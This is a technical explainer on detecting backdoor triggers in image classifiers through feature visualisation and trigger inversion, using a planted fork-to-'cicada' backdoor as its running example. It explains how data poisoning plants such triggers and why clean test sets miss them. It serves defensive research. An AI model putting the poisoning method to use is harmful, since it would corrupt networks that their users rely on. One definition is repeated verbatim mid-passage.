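# Visualisation methods for detecting backdoor triggers in neural networks

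## What a backdoor is and what a picture of a network can show

A backdoor, or trojan, is a planted association that makes a neural network give a chosen output whenever a certain feature, called the trigger, appears in its input. Without the trigger, the network behaves like any other, so its owner has no obvious reason to suspect it. In the standard demonstration, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a recogniser of American traffic signs that worked normally until a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, appeared on a stop sign. It then reported a speed-limit sign more than 90% of the time. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network gave the same wrong answer with 95% confidence. They were concerned about people who pay someone else to train a network or who download a finished one.

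Visualisation methods are meant for someone who has the network but does not know what trigger, if any, it contains. Some produce images that strongly activate part of the network, and others translate its internal activity into recognisable concepts. Most of the evidence about these methods comes from image classifiers.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and passes the list through a series of layers. A layer consists of many units, the internal neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation. If a₀ stands for the pixels, the activations of layer i are

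aᵢ = φ(Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function φ, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training finds good values for the weights W and constants b. In a convolutional network, the type used in most backdoor visualisation experiments, a neuron depends on only a small area of the previous layer. Neurons in the same channel share their weights, so a channel responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. Writers in this field often say "neuron" when they mean a whole channel.

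The network computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class from the last of these layers, the penultimate layer. ImageNet, the collection of photographs that most of this research uses, has 1,000 classes, so a network trained on it has 1,000 logits. The softmax function converts them to probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zₖ is the logit of class k, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), treat a logit as the evidence for its class, and a probability as how likely the class is given the evidence for every class. If every other logit goes down, the probability of "cicada" can go up even though its own logit hasn't changed and nothing in the picture resembles a cicada.

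A backdoor usually consists of particular weight values, and sometimes its effect is clear in particular neurons. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network that were active if and only if the trigger was in the image. A picture of what excites such a neuron should look something like the trigger. But they found these neurons by comparing average activations on clean images and on images with the trigger, which a user who has never seen the trigger cannot do.

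### Planting a fork

The running example is a backdoor that Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They started with a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, already trained on ImageNet. They picked "cicada" at random as the target class, which is the class the backdoor makes the network output. They used an automatic detector to find training photographs that happened to contain a fork, and changed the labels of these photographs to "cicada" without altering any pixels. The relabelled photographs made up about 1 in every 1,500 training images. They then trained the network for two more passes over the data. Planting a backdoor through corrupted training examples is called data poisoning.

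Planting the backdoor required no change to the training procedure. Training lowers the total error over all the labelled images, clean and poisoned, and treats false labels the same as true ones. Weights that label ordinary photographs correctly and also classify images with forks as "cicada" therefore have a lower total error than weights that only label ordinary photographs correctly. Casper and colleagues point out that any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food in much the same way.

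Suppose the finished network now goes to a user, who tests it on clean photographs, finds it satisfactory and deploys it. Somebody submits a picture of a dinner table with a fork beside the plate, and the answer may be "cicada". How often this happens is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the target output. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) gives it as

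P( ŷ(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ),

where x is an image of true class y, T adds the trigger, ŷ is the network's label and t is the target class. The condition y ≠ t leaves out pictures that really do show cicadas, since these would count as successes with no backdoor at all. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, use the plainer ratio of backdoor activations to triggered inputs.

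The rate for the fork is 30.8%, which is low for the field. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) observes that attackers typically optimise for a high rate. The effect is still large, because a wrong label chosen at random from 1,000 classes would be "cicada" about one time in a thousand.

### Why a clean test set misses the trigger

The natural way to check a network from an untrusted source is to measure its accuracy on labelled images it was not trained on. In Gu and colleagues' account of the attack, the user accepts the network if its accuracy reaches some threshold, so the attacker need only stay above it. This was easy in their experiments on handwritten digits, where the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave triggered digits a label other than the one the attacker chose at most 0.09% of the time.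 Because the user's test images are all clean, accuracy on them does not show how the network treats images that contain the trigger.

Forks are a slightly different case because they appear in ordinary photographs. Some will be in the test set, but probably too few to make the backdoor easy to notice. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images. If forks occur there as often as the relabelled ones did in training, about 33 images contain one. At a success rate of 30.8%, the network would label roughly ten of these "cicada", or 0.02% of the set. A tester who read through every error might find a few of them among thousands of ordinary mistakes.

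Casper and colleagues did record a fall of 2.9 percentage points in clean accuracy, but their network contained the fork backdoor and all the others in a benchmark, so the figure reflects their combined effect. A user who never had the original network couldn't measure this fall. Low accuracy also has innocent causes. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community that built over 19,000 networks, roughly half of them with backdoors, to test detectors. Ordinary misclassification caused false alarms throughout the programme.

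### Kinds of trigger

The type of trigger determines what a visualisation would have to show. Casper and colleagues distinguish patch, style and natural-feature triggers. A patch trigger is a small image, such as a smiley emoji, pasted into a larger one. Their patches measured 64 by 64 pixels in images of 224 by 224, about a twelfth of the area. They varied the colours and position and blurred the edges so that the network could not simply learn to respond to a sharp border. A style trigger is a texture, such as elephant skin, that an algorithm applies to the whole image. It has no specific location, which makes it harder to find with any method that searches for a compact region.

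The fork is a natural-feature trigger, an object that occurs naturally in the scene. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) explain in *Natural Backdoor Datasets* how existing photographs can supply such triggers. If an attacker relabels every picture of a table with a pencil on it as "chair", the pencil becomes the trigger. Earlier work with physical objects had needed thousands of specially taken photographs. The attacker never has to edit an image, since putting the object in front of the camera is enough.

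Triggers also differ in scope. The fork is universal, so it works on images of any class. A class-universal trigger works only on images of one source class. Reese and colleagues call these scopes "global" and "class-conditional". One of the class-universal patches, a green star, makes the network label wallets as orangutans and is meant to have no effect on images of other classes. For every poisoned wallet image, Casper and colleagues also added the star to an image of another class and kept that image's correct label. Scope affects how many possibilities a search has to cover. With 1,000 classes, there are 1,000 possible targets for a universal trigger, but 999,000 possible pairs of source and target for a class-universal one.

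### Detection, identification and localisation

"Finding a backdoor" can mean three things. Detection is deciding whether a network has a backdoor. Trigger identification is working out what the trigger is, which in this example is a fork. Localisation is finding which inputs activate the backdoor, or which pixels within them do. Here, that means separating the photographs that contain a fork from the others, or outlining the fork within a photograph.

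It is possible to do one of these and fail at another. Reese and colleagues describe detectors that look for statistical anomalies in a network's weights without running the network on any images. Such a detector might correctly flag the fork network, but its user still wouldn't know that the trigger was a fork. Someone else might establish that the network labels forks "cicada" but be unable to say whether anybody planted the association, because *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) shows that networks nobody has tampered with also contain triggers. An outline around the right part of the dinner table doesn't show whether the network is responding to the fork's shape, its metallic shine or the edge of the plate next to it. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) made identification a separate task, in which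 contestants knew that the network held four undisclosed triggers and had to name them.

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, measured the gap between detection and localisation. They used twelve normal ResNet-50 networks, identical except for the random seed used in training, and six with backdoors. For a given input image, they made the same kind of visualisation from every network. They divided the average distance between the suspect network's visualisation and the normal networks' visualisations by the average distance among the normal ones. A ratio well above 1 marks the suspect as unusual. A method passed the detection test if the suspect's ratio, averaged over 50 clean images, exceeded that of every normal network. For localisation, they used 40 clean images and 40 with the trigger, and measured how often a random triggered image got a higher ratio than a random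 clean one, which would be 50% by chance.

One of their methods, Caricatures, synthesises an image that reproduces the pattern of activation a given input causes in some layer. It detected all six backdoored networks, but its localisation was about as good as guessing in the earlier layers and reached 69% to 93% only in the deepest layer they tried. Integrated Gradients, which scores each pixel's contribution to a logit, gave nearly the reverse result, detecting one network of the six but localising at 94% to 99%. A likely reason is that the detection test used clean images, on which a backdoored network may rely on much the same pixels as a normal one, whereas the scores concentrate on a trigger when the image contains one. Caricatures' perfect detection result deserves somewhat less weight because half of these backdoors came from poisoning 30% to 50% of the training data, against less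 than 0.1% for the fork, and because Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy to pass.

### Explaining a given image and constructing a new one

Integrated Gradients is an attribution method. Such methods produce an attribution map, or saliency map, which shows how much each pixel of a given input contributed to an output. The map can show a trigger only if the trigger is already in the image. For the dinner table classified as "cicada", it may highlight the area around the fork, but for a photograph of a wallet without the trigger, it can only show how much the wallet's pixels contributed. A user who has an image containing the trigger, and has noticed that its label is wrong, has nearly found the trigger before making any map.

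Feature synthesis does not need a triggered image. The simplest version starts with random noise and a chosen logit, such as the one for "cicada". It uses calculus to find how to change each pixel to raise the logit, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats this many times until the noise has become a picture that the network scores very highly as a cicada. The same procedure works on an internal neuron. Other versions optimise a patch to paste into clean photographs, or search a large set of ordinary images for ones that have the desired effect. The user needs only the network and, for some versions, clean images, which users normally have.

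The visualisation produces a candidate trigger. Somebody still has to recognise the fork in it, then test the guess by adding forks to new photographs and counting how many the network classifies as cicadas. The user also does not know the target class, and may have to go through all 1,000 logits. Even at the right logit, the image may well show an insect instead of a fork, because the network also learned "cicada" from many genuine photographs of cicadas.

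## Images that maximise an output logit or an internal neuron

Activation maximisation, which turns random noise into a picture the network scores highly, goes back to a 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) recount this history in *Don't trust your eyes*, though they doubt that networks process such pictures in the same way as photographs. Later researchers kept the core of the method and mostly changed the constraints on what the picture may look like. These constraints matter in a backdoor search because a constraint that makes pictures easier to read can also keep the trigger out of them.

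### Following the gradient

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. The procedure fills this list with random values and runs the network on it, which gives some activation a(x) for the chosen neuron or logit. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule, then gives the derivative of a(x) with respect to every number in the list. If the derivative for the red value of one pixel is 2, raising that value by 0.01 will raise the activation by about 0.02. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

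x ← x + η ∇ₓa(x),

where ∇ₓa(x) is the gradient, the full set of derivatives, and η is a small step size. The network then runs on the new image and the cycle repeats. For most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took 2,560 steps with Adam, a common refinement that adapts the step size for each number.

The user chooses a(x), which can be the activation of one neuron at one position, the activation of a whole channel, or a logit. Maximising a whole channel tends to fill the picture with copies of one pattern, because every pixel lies close to the centre of some neuron's field of view (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, 2018). a(x) can also combine neurons. For example, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the sum of the activations of several neurons that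 contribute to a prediction.

The target logit is the obvious thing to maximise when looking for a backdoor, since the trigger must affect it whichever internal neurons are involved. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximising logits gave better images than maximising probabilities, perhaps because a probability can be raised just by lowering the other logits. Olah and his co-authors also suggest that the softmax function may be harder to optimise through.

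### Noise and how to suppress it

Optimising an image without further constraints drives the activation very high but mostly produces noise, made up of fine, meaningless patterns. *Feature Visualization* traces these patterns partly to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that fool a network. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same kind of artefact with a different objective, which maximises how closely the activations point in a chosen direction, regardless of their size.

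One remedy is to subtract a penalty. Total variation, TV(x), adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is large for noise and small for smooth areas. A second penalty, the sum of the squared pixel values, discourages extreme colours. Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing. A pattern that depends on the exact alignment of pixels loses its effect when the image moves, whereas a fork moved slightly to the left is still a fork. *SALVE* (2025) combines both penalties with random transformations. In symbols, the search is for

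x* = argmaxₓ { E_τ[a(τ(x))] − λ₁TV(x) − λ₂‖x‖² },

where τ is a random transformation, E_τ is the average over such transformations, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. In practice each step uses one random draw of τ, and many steps together approximate the average.

Researchers transform the image by very different amounts. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts it by up to 16 pixels and then by up to 8 more, rescales it by at most 5% and rotates it by at most 5 degrees. In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) tried 125 combinations of transformation strengths on the goldfish class and kept the one whose image produced activations most like those of real goldfish photographs. That combination rescales the image by up to 30%, rotates it by up to 180 degrees and shifts it by up to half its width. The five best combinations scored between 0.560 and 0.564 on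 this measure, so the choice among them hardly matters for goldfish.

Regularisation could matter more for a trigger than for an ordinary object. The settings that make a goldfish recognisable would tend to erase a trigger like the single bright pixel in Gu and colleagues' digit experiment, because a total-variation penalty discourages isolated bright pixels and random shifts move the pixel out of its corner. A fork or emoji trigger is much larger and should survive small shifts, although rotation by up to 180 degrees favours features that the network recognises at any angle.

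### Pixels, waves and pattern-producing networks

The optimiser can change a set of numbers θ, from which a function g computes the image, x = g(θ), instead of changing pixels directly. As long as g is differentiable, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to θ. The objective is the same, but the resulting image may be very different. Mordvintsev and colleagues explain that there are usually many images that no small change can improve, and the choice of g affects which of them the optimiser reaches from a given start. They also note that some choices of g make certain images impossible to produce.

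Direct pixel optimisation makes almost no assumptions about the image. Each pixel can take any value independently of its neighbours, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. Unusual features can therefore appear, but noise can appear just as easily.

In the Fourier parameterisation, θ holds the strengths and positions of a set of waves, from broad ones that span the image to ripples a few pixels wide, and their sum is the image. The method in *Feature Visualization* rescales the waves so that each carries equal energy in typical data. Since photographs have most of their energy in the broad waves, a step of a given size then changes large shapes more than fine detail. The method also corrects for the correlation between colours, measured in the training images. It assumes that neighbouring pixels are related in the same way everywhere in a picture. The parameterisation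 can still represent any image, so fine noise can form if the gradient pushes towards it for long enough. Olah and his co-authors could not tell whether the change of coordinates only speeds up the search or also leads to different images.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) constrain the image further in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of each wave at a natural level and optimises only its phase, which determines where the crests fall. This rules out many unnatural pictures but still allows many others, such as the cloudy textures that waves with natural strengths and random phases produce. Their claim that the method keeps the picture within the space of natural images is therefore too strong.

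A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, is a small neural network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour:

(u, v) → (r, g, b).

A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is a small network that computes a colour from a point's coordinates. Applying it to every point on a grid gives an image, and the optimiser adjusts the network's weights. Nearby points have similar coordinates, so they tend to get similar colours. Each weight affects the whole image, so large shapes emerge before details. Deeper CPPNs produce finer detail, but *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis* (Tesfaldet et al., 2019) still describes the images as overly smooth.

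These assumptions suit different triggers. A smiley emoji consists of a few flat areas of colour with smooth outlines, which a CPPN can draw easily. Elephant skin and wood grain depend on fine repeated detail, which the Fourier method represents more naturally. A fork falls in between, with a simple outline but narrow tines. These predictions are based only on how the images are built. When Casper and colleagues tested both methods with Lucent, a public software library, CPPN pictures of the target logit helped people much more than Fourier ones, and neither worked for styles.

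Mordvintsev and colleagues also describe a way to show which parts of a picture matter. They give each pixel an opacity α between 0 and 1 and lay the picture over a different random background at every step. They multiply the objective by 1 − mean(α), which makes it zero for a fully opaque picture. Keeping a region opaque therefore helps only if covering the background there raises the activation enough to offset the smaller multiplier. If the trigger is a small object, the rest of the picture can become transparent. The method still does not determine which of the features that raise a logit appears in the opaque part.

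### Why the cicada can hide the fork

In a ResNet-50, the logit of the target class t is a weighted sum of the penultimate activations,

zₜ(x) = Σⱼ wₜⱼhⱼ(x) + bₜ,

where hⱼ(x) is the activation of neuron j, wₜⱼ is its weight for class t, and bₜ is a constant. Neurons that respond to wings, compound eyes and striped abdomens will have positive weights for "cicada". In the network with the planted backdoor, so will whatever neurons respond to forks. Maximising zₜ produces whichever combination gives the largest total.

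A high attack success rate doesn't guarantee that the trigger will be visible in the visualisation. A fork works as a trigger if it raises the cicada logit above the other 999 logits for the same photograph, but it appears in the visualisation only if it raises that logit at least as efficiently as parts of a cicada do. Suppose that a picture full of cicadas can reach a cicada logit of 30, and that the best picture of forks reaches 12, with no other logit above 9. The network labels the fork picture "cicada", so the backdoor works, but the visualisation will show insects, which reach the higher logit. The fork is probably especially unlikely to appear, because its success rate is low.

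Selecting which pictures to keep can make this worse. Casper and colleagues made 100 pictures with each method and kept the ten with the best value of the objective, which for a target logit means the ten with the highest logits. If a few of the 100 showed forks, they would be among the first discarded, although a person looking for a trigger would want to see them.

The value that the optimiser reaches can be informative even when the picture is not. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, maximise the margin

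z_c(x) − max_{k≠c} z_k(x)

for every class c, starting from several random images, and keep the largest value for each class. A backdoor tends to make the margin of its target class unusually large, so they flag a class whose value stands out from the rest. The method needs no clean images and makes no assumption about the type of trigger. It leaves the trigger unidentified, but it could reduce 1,000 logits to one or two that deserve a closer look. The authors expect this signature only when the attack success rate is high enough, so it might well miss the fork.

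### Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow designed Prototype Generation to show what a network has learned about a class with as few assumptions about images as possible. They optimise pixels directly, because they found that the Fourier version gave unrepresentative pictures. Before aiming at any class, they adjust the initial noise until all the logits are roughly equal, so that the starting point favours no class. They then minimise

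L(x) = −zₜ(x) + L_hf(x)

under the large random transformations described above, where L_hf penalises differences between adjacent pixels. The whole process takes 512 steps.

In their test on a ResNet-18 that nobody had tampered with, the picture for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, while the one for "mortarboard" had only a faint face. From this, Tagade and Rumbelow predicted that adding a face to a picture of a mortarboard would make the network more likely to call it an academic gown. Accuracy was 92.3% on mortarboards without faces and 70.5% on those with faces, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. The face was in effect a weak trigger that nobody had planted. They also predicted lower accuracy for dark-skinned people in gowns, and found 60%, compared with 72.5% for light-skinned people. With about 50 photographs in each group,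 a difference of that size could be due to chance.

Both predictions started from a feature prominent enough to dominate the picture, but planted triggers are often less prominent. When Tagade and Rumbelow entered the method in the SaTML competition, they found that maximising the logit favoured strong natural features and obscured subtler ones such as triggers. They replaced the logit with a cosine-similarity objective and added a term that rewards variety, as Casper and colleagues describe in the competition report.

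Cosine similarity measures the direction of a list of numbers and ignores its overall size. *Probing the Probes* gives an objective of this kind as

f(x)·v / ‖f(x)‖,

where f(x) is a list of activations and v is the desired direction. One way to use it here is to let f(x) be the list of logits and v a list with 1 for the target class and 0 elsewhere. The objective then becomes zₜ/‖z‖, the target logit divided by the overall size of all the logits.

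The two pictures can be scored this way, using invented logits for the other classes. The picture of cicadas has a cicada logit of 30, but it also looks somewhat like a grasshopper and a cricket, each with a logit of 20. If the other logits are near zero, its score is 30/√(30² + 20² + 20²), or about 0.73. The picture of forks has logits of 12 for "cicada", 4 for "spatula" and 3 for "plate", so it scores higher, at 12/√(12² + 4² + 3²), or about 0.92. This depends on the fork having little effect on other classes. If its association with food raised the logit for "plate" from 3 to 12, its score would fall to about 0.69, below the score for the cicadas.

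The variety term can help in such a case because it applies to a group of pictures that the optimiser makes together. *Feature Visualization* has one version of such a term. For each picture, it builds a table G whose entry Gᵢⱼ measures how strongly channels i and j respond at the same places:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ_{u,v} hᵢ(u, v) hⱼ(u, v).

It then adds to the objective

C = −Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b),

where a and b run over the pictures in the group and cos compares their tables as long lists of numbers. If every picture shows the same insect, the tables are alike and C is very negative. Replacing one insect with a fork raises C, and may raise it enough to make up for the lower logit.

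But the optimiser can vary the pictures in other ways, for example by showing a cicada from above, a cicada from the side and a close-up of a wing. Olah and his colleagues warn that rewarding variety can introduce unrelated objects, such as eyes. Someone looking for a trigger could easily mistake one of these objects for it. In the SaTML competition, the team using Prototype Generation found three of the four undisclosed triggers, but strong natural features still dominated many of the pictures. The team concluded that when a class has many natural features, reliable results would probably need larger groups of pictures and careful tuning of the variety term. That would be a lot of work for a user who has to examine 1,000 classes.

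### Staying closer to real photographs

Some recent methods instead tie the picture more closely to real data. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the picture's activations to those of real images rather than maximising an activation. For a given class, it takes a random set of real images and records how strongly each channel responds across each image. It sorts these values from lowest to highest, does the same for the synthetic picture, and minimises the squared differences between the two sorted lists. For example, a wing channel may respond strongly at four places in a photograph of a cicada. A picture with fifty copies of a wing has far too many large values, so the optimiser removes most of the wings. Unlike Caricatures, VITAL imitates a set of images rather than a single one.

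VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise than those made by MACO or the Fourier method. When Görgün and colleagues made pictures of ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50, the network assigned 99.9% of VITAL's pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.4% for MACO and 21.3% for the Fourier method. The last two figures are surprisingly low, since both methods maximise the intended class's logit, and they show that raising one logit often raises others too. Görgün and colleagues also tested the pictures with CLIP, a separate model that measures the similarity between images and text. It chose the right class name for 66.6% of VITAL's pictures, 12.9% of MACO's and 6.7% of the Fourier ones, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. VITAL takes about 40 seconds per picture, so all 1,000 logits would take about 11 hours.

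These figures measure how well a picture represents the class its label names, not how well it reveals a trigger. For the backdoored logit, VITAL would use clean photographs of cicadas as its reference. Few if any would contain a fork, so matching them would produce a good picture of a cicada but make the fork less likely to appear. An auditor with the poisoned training data could use the images labelled "cicada" instead, but would then see the forks just by looking through them.

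Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to looking for a single best picture. They propose drawing many pictures from

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z,

where p(x) is how common an image is among natural images, s(x) is its activation, β sets how much activation counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0, the samples are ordinary photographs. At β = 1, an image whose activation is 3 units higher than another's becomes about 20 times more likely relative to it than before. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, in the sense of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The alternative of keeping only images above a fixed activation threshold tends to select many that barely pass it, and a small change in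 the threshold can change the selection. Zhou and colleagues draw their samples with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps, and use the activation to guide each step.

The paper applies the method to internal features, but s(x) could in principle be the cicada logit. Since forks are common in photographs, some samples might then contain forks even if insects score higher. Choosing β is difficult because a low value leaves mostly unrelated photographs, and a value high enough to exclude them also favours insects over forks. A pasted emoji would be even harder to find this way, because p(x) is small for photographs containing one.

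### Choosing which internal neurons to visualise

Maximising a neuron that responds mainly to the trigger would keep cicada features from competing with the trigger in the image. Gu and colleagues needed images containing the trigger to find such neurons. A user without those images needs another way to choose which neurons to visualise, because the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048, far too many to inspect for every possible target class.

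To choose which penultimate neurons to visualise, Casper and colleagues ran clean validation images through the network and doubled each neuron's activation in turn, leaving the others unchanged. They measured how much this raised the target logit on average, then visualised the ten neurons that raised it most, using both Fourier and CPPN images.

Because the last layer is linear, the effect of doubling is easy to calculate. Before the change, neuron j contributes wₜⱼhⱼ(x) to the logit, and afterwards it contributes twice as much. The rise is therefore wₜⱼhⱼ(x), and its average over the clean images is

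scoreⱼ = wₜⱼ × mean(hⱼ).

The rule ranks neurons by weight times mean activation on clean images. This favours neurons that are often active on those images, which a trigger neuron should not be. Suppose an ordinary neuron has a weight of 0.3 for "cicada" and a mean activation of 0.9, giving a score of 0.27. A trigger neuron with a weight of 2.0 and a mean activation of 0.01 scores 0.02, so the rule ranks it below the ordinary neuron.

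The low mean can conceal a large effect. If forks occur in one clean image in 1,500, and the trigger neuron has an activation of 15 on those images and zero on all others, its mean activation is 0.01. But when a fork appears, the neuron adds 2.0 × 15 = 30 to the cicada logit. The green star never occurs in clean images, so a neuron that responded only to the star would score zero whatever its weight.

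This weakness is inferred from the rule, and the numbers are invented. The rule could still select a trigger neuron that also responds to common objects. Pictures of internal neurons helped people less than pictures of the target logit, but Casper and colleagues offer other explanations. They think that a network usually recognises a trigger through several neurons together, and that visualising ten neurons adds many irrelevant features. A poor selection rule could also contribute, and the recognition results can't distinguish between these causes.

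Other rankings also have problems. Ranking by weight alone would put the trigger neuron above the ordinary one, 2.0 against 0.3, and would need no images. But it would also rank neurons highly if they have large weights and activations that are always tiny. BackdoorBench's *Analysis Tools*, a set of programs for studying backdoored networks, include a measure called trigger activation change, the average difference in a neuron's activation between images with and without the trigger. This measures the neuron's response to the trigger directly, but requires images that contain it. The tools can also compute each neuron's Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast its output can change as its input changes, without any images. A high value makes a neuron worth inspecting, but doesn't establish that it responds to a trigger.

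Even the right neuron may give a misleading picture. *Feature Visualization* includes a neuron that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. The simple procedure produced one picture, and the mixture became clear only when Olah and his co-authors added the variety term. If a neuron responds to forks but more strongly to garden rakes, maximising its activation may well produce a rake.

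## Reconstructing the trigger as a small mask and pattern

Trigger inversion starts with clean photographs instead of noise and searches for the smallest change that makes the network give all of them a chosen label. This reduces the advantage that insects have over forks, because a picture full of insects would have to cover a whole photograph of a wallet to relabel it. A small trigger with the same effect changes far fewer pixels.

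Wang, Yao and colleagues built a backdoor detector on this idea in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). Most of the other methods described here are variations on it from the next five years.

### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse represents a trigger as a mask m and a pattern Δ. The pattern holds a colour for every pixel of the image. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the original colour the pattern replaces. Applying both to an image x gives

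x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ,

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For a pasted emoji, the mask would be 1 inside the emoji's outline and 0 everywhere else. Earlier attacks used only these two values, but the search allows everything in between so that it can follow gradients.

For each class t, the search solves

min_{m,Δ} { E_x[ℓ(t, f(x′))] + λ‖m‖₁ }.

Here f is the network, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the probability of class t rises. ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels the trigger covers. The average E_x runs over the user's clean images, so a single mask and pattern must work on all of them. The number λ weights the mask's size against the loss. Raising one mask value by 0.1 improves the objective only if it lowers the average loss by more than 0.1λ, so pixels that contribute little drop out of the mask. Wang and colleagues adjusted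 λ during the search to keep the share of images classified as t above 99%.

The user runs this search once for every class and compares the mask sizes. Making the network classify every image as one particular class normally takes a fairly large change to the images. But if somebody has planted a reliable patch trigger for class t, that patch already has this effect, so the smallest mask for t should be no larger than the patch.

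Suppose a network has seven classes with mask sizes of 20, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 120. The median is 100. The masks differ from it by 80, 10, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 20, and the median of these differences is 10. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives about 14.8, which is comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The first class scores 80/14.8, or about 5.4. Neural Cleanse flags this class because its score is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. It doesn't flag the class with a mask of 120, which scores only 1.3 and is larger than the median. Using the mean and standard deviation would work less well because the small mask distorts both. The first class would then score about 2.2, barely over the threshold.

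The test distinguished all six backdoored networks that Wang and colleagues tried, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, from clean versions of the same networks. The most suspicious class scored above 3 in every backdoored network and below 2 in every clean one. But in a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the test also flagged 23 classes that were not targets. Chance can't fully explain these extra classes. About 29 would fall below the threshold by chance if mask sizes followed a normal distribution, but none did in the clean version. Wang and colleagues suggest that these classes are easier to attack than the rest. A user would still have to work out which of the 24 recovered patterns somebody had planted.

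In four of the backdoored networks, the planted trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. The recovered triggers appeared in the same corner and looked roughly similar. In the network with the largest images of the four, the square covered 576 pixels but the recovered mask covered only 171. Wang and colleagues explain such differences by noting that the network may respond best to a slightly different shape from the one the attacker used, and that the size penalty removes redundant pixels.

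The other two networks came from an attack that designs its trigger to excite particular neurons. One of them had a square trigger of 3,481 pixels. Neural Cleanse recovered a mask of only 311 pixels, which was in a different part of the image and looked different. Yet the recovered triggers in all six networks relabelled more than 97.5% of images.

Detection still works despite this kind of mismatch. The smallest mask can be no larger than the planted trigger, and a more compact substitute makes the target class stand out even more. The mismatch does make the planted trigger harder to identify, because a user who sees the substitute learns the target class but not what the attacker would put in front of the camera.

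The method would probably fail earlier with the fork. Adding a fork changes the label to "cicada" in only 30.8% of images, far short of 99%, and forks can appear anywhere in a scene and at any angle, while the mask stays fixed. The optimiser would have to add other features until almost every photograph changed its label, and those features might well be parts of a cicada.

### Changing where the search looks

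Neural Cleanse returns a mask and pattern for every class, whether or not there is a backdoor, because the optimiser always produces some solution. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that Neural Cleanse failed almost completely when the size, shape and position of the planted trigger were varied. TABOR adds terms to the objective that penalise typical wrong answers. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two of these, a large pattern that doesn't overlap the planted trigger and a pattern that covers the trigger but surrounds it with noise. TABOR also uses a new measure of trigger quality in the outlier test. Guo and colleagues tested only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image, so their success is weak evidence that TABOR can recover a trigger such as a fork. Casper and colleagues later included TABOR among the methods they tested with human readers.

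*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes another method from 2019, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS). ABS raises the activations of internal neurons while clean images pass through the network, and looks for neurons that push many images into the same class. It then optimises a trigger to excite those neurons, and reports a backdoor if the trigger causes the expected misclassification.

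This avoids a separate search for every class, but it fails if ABS chooses the wrong neurons. In one network from the TrojAI programme, the neuron responsible for the backdoor ranked 134th by its effect on the target logit, so a search based on the top ten neurons missed the trigger. The doubling rule that Casper and colleagues used could fail in the same way.

Neural Cleanse took more than 55 hours to check an ImageNet network for universal triggers alone. Checking for both universal and class-universal triggers on ImageNet would take a million searches. Shen and colleagues designed K-Arm to save computing time without discarding the right class too early.

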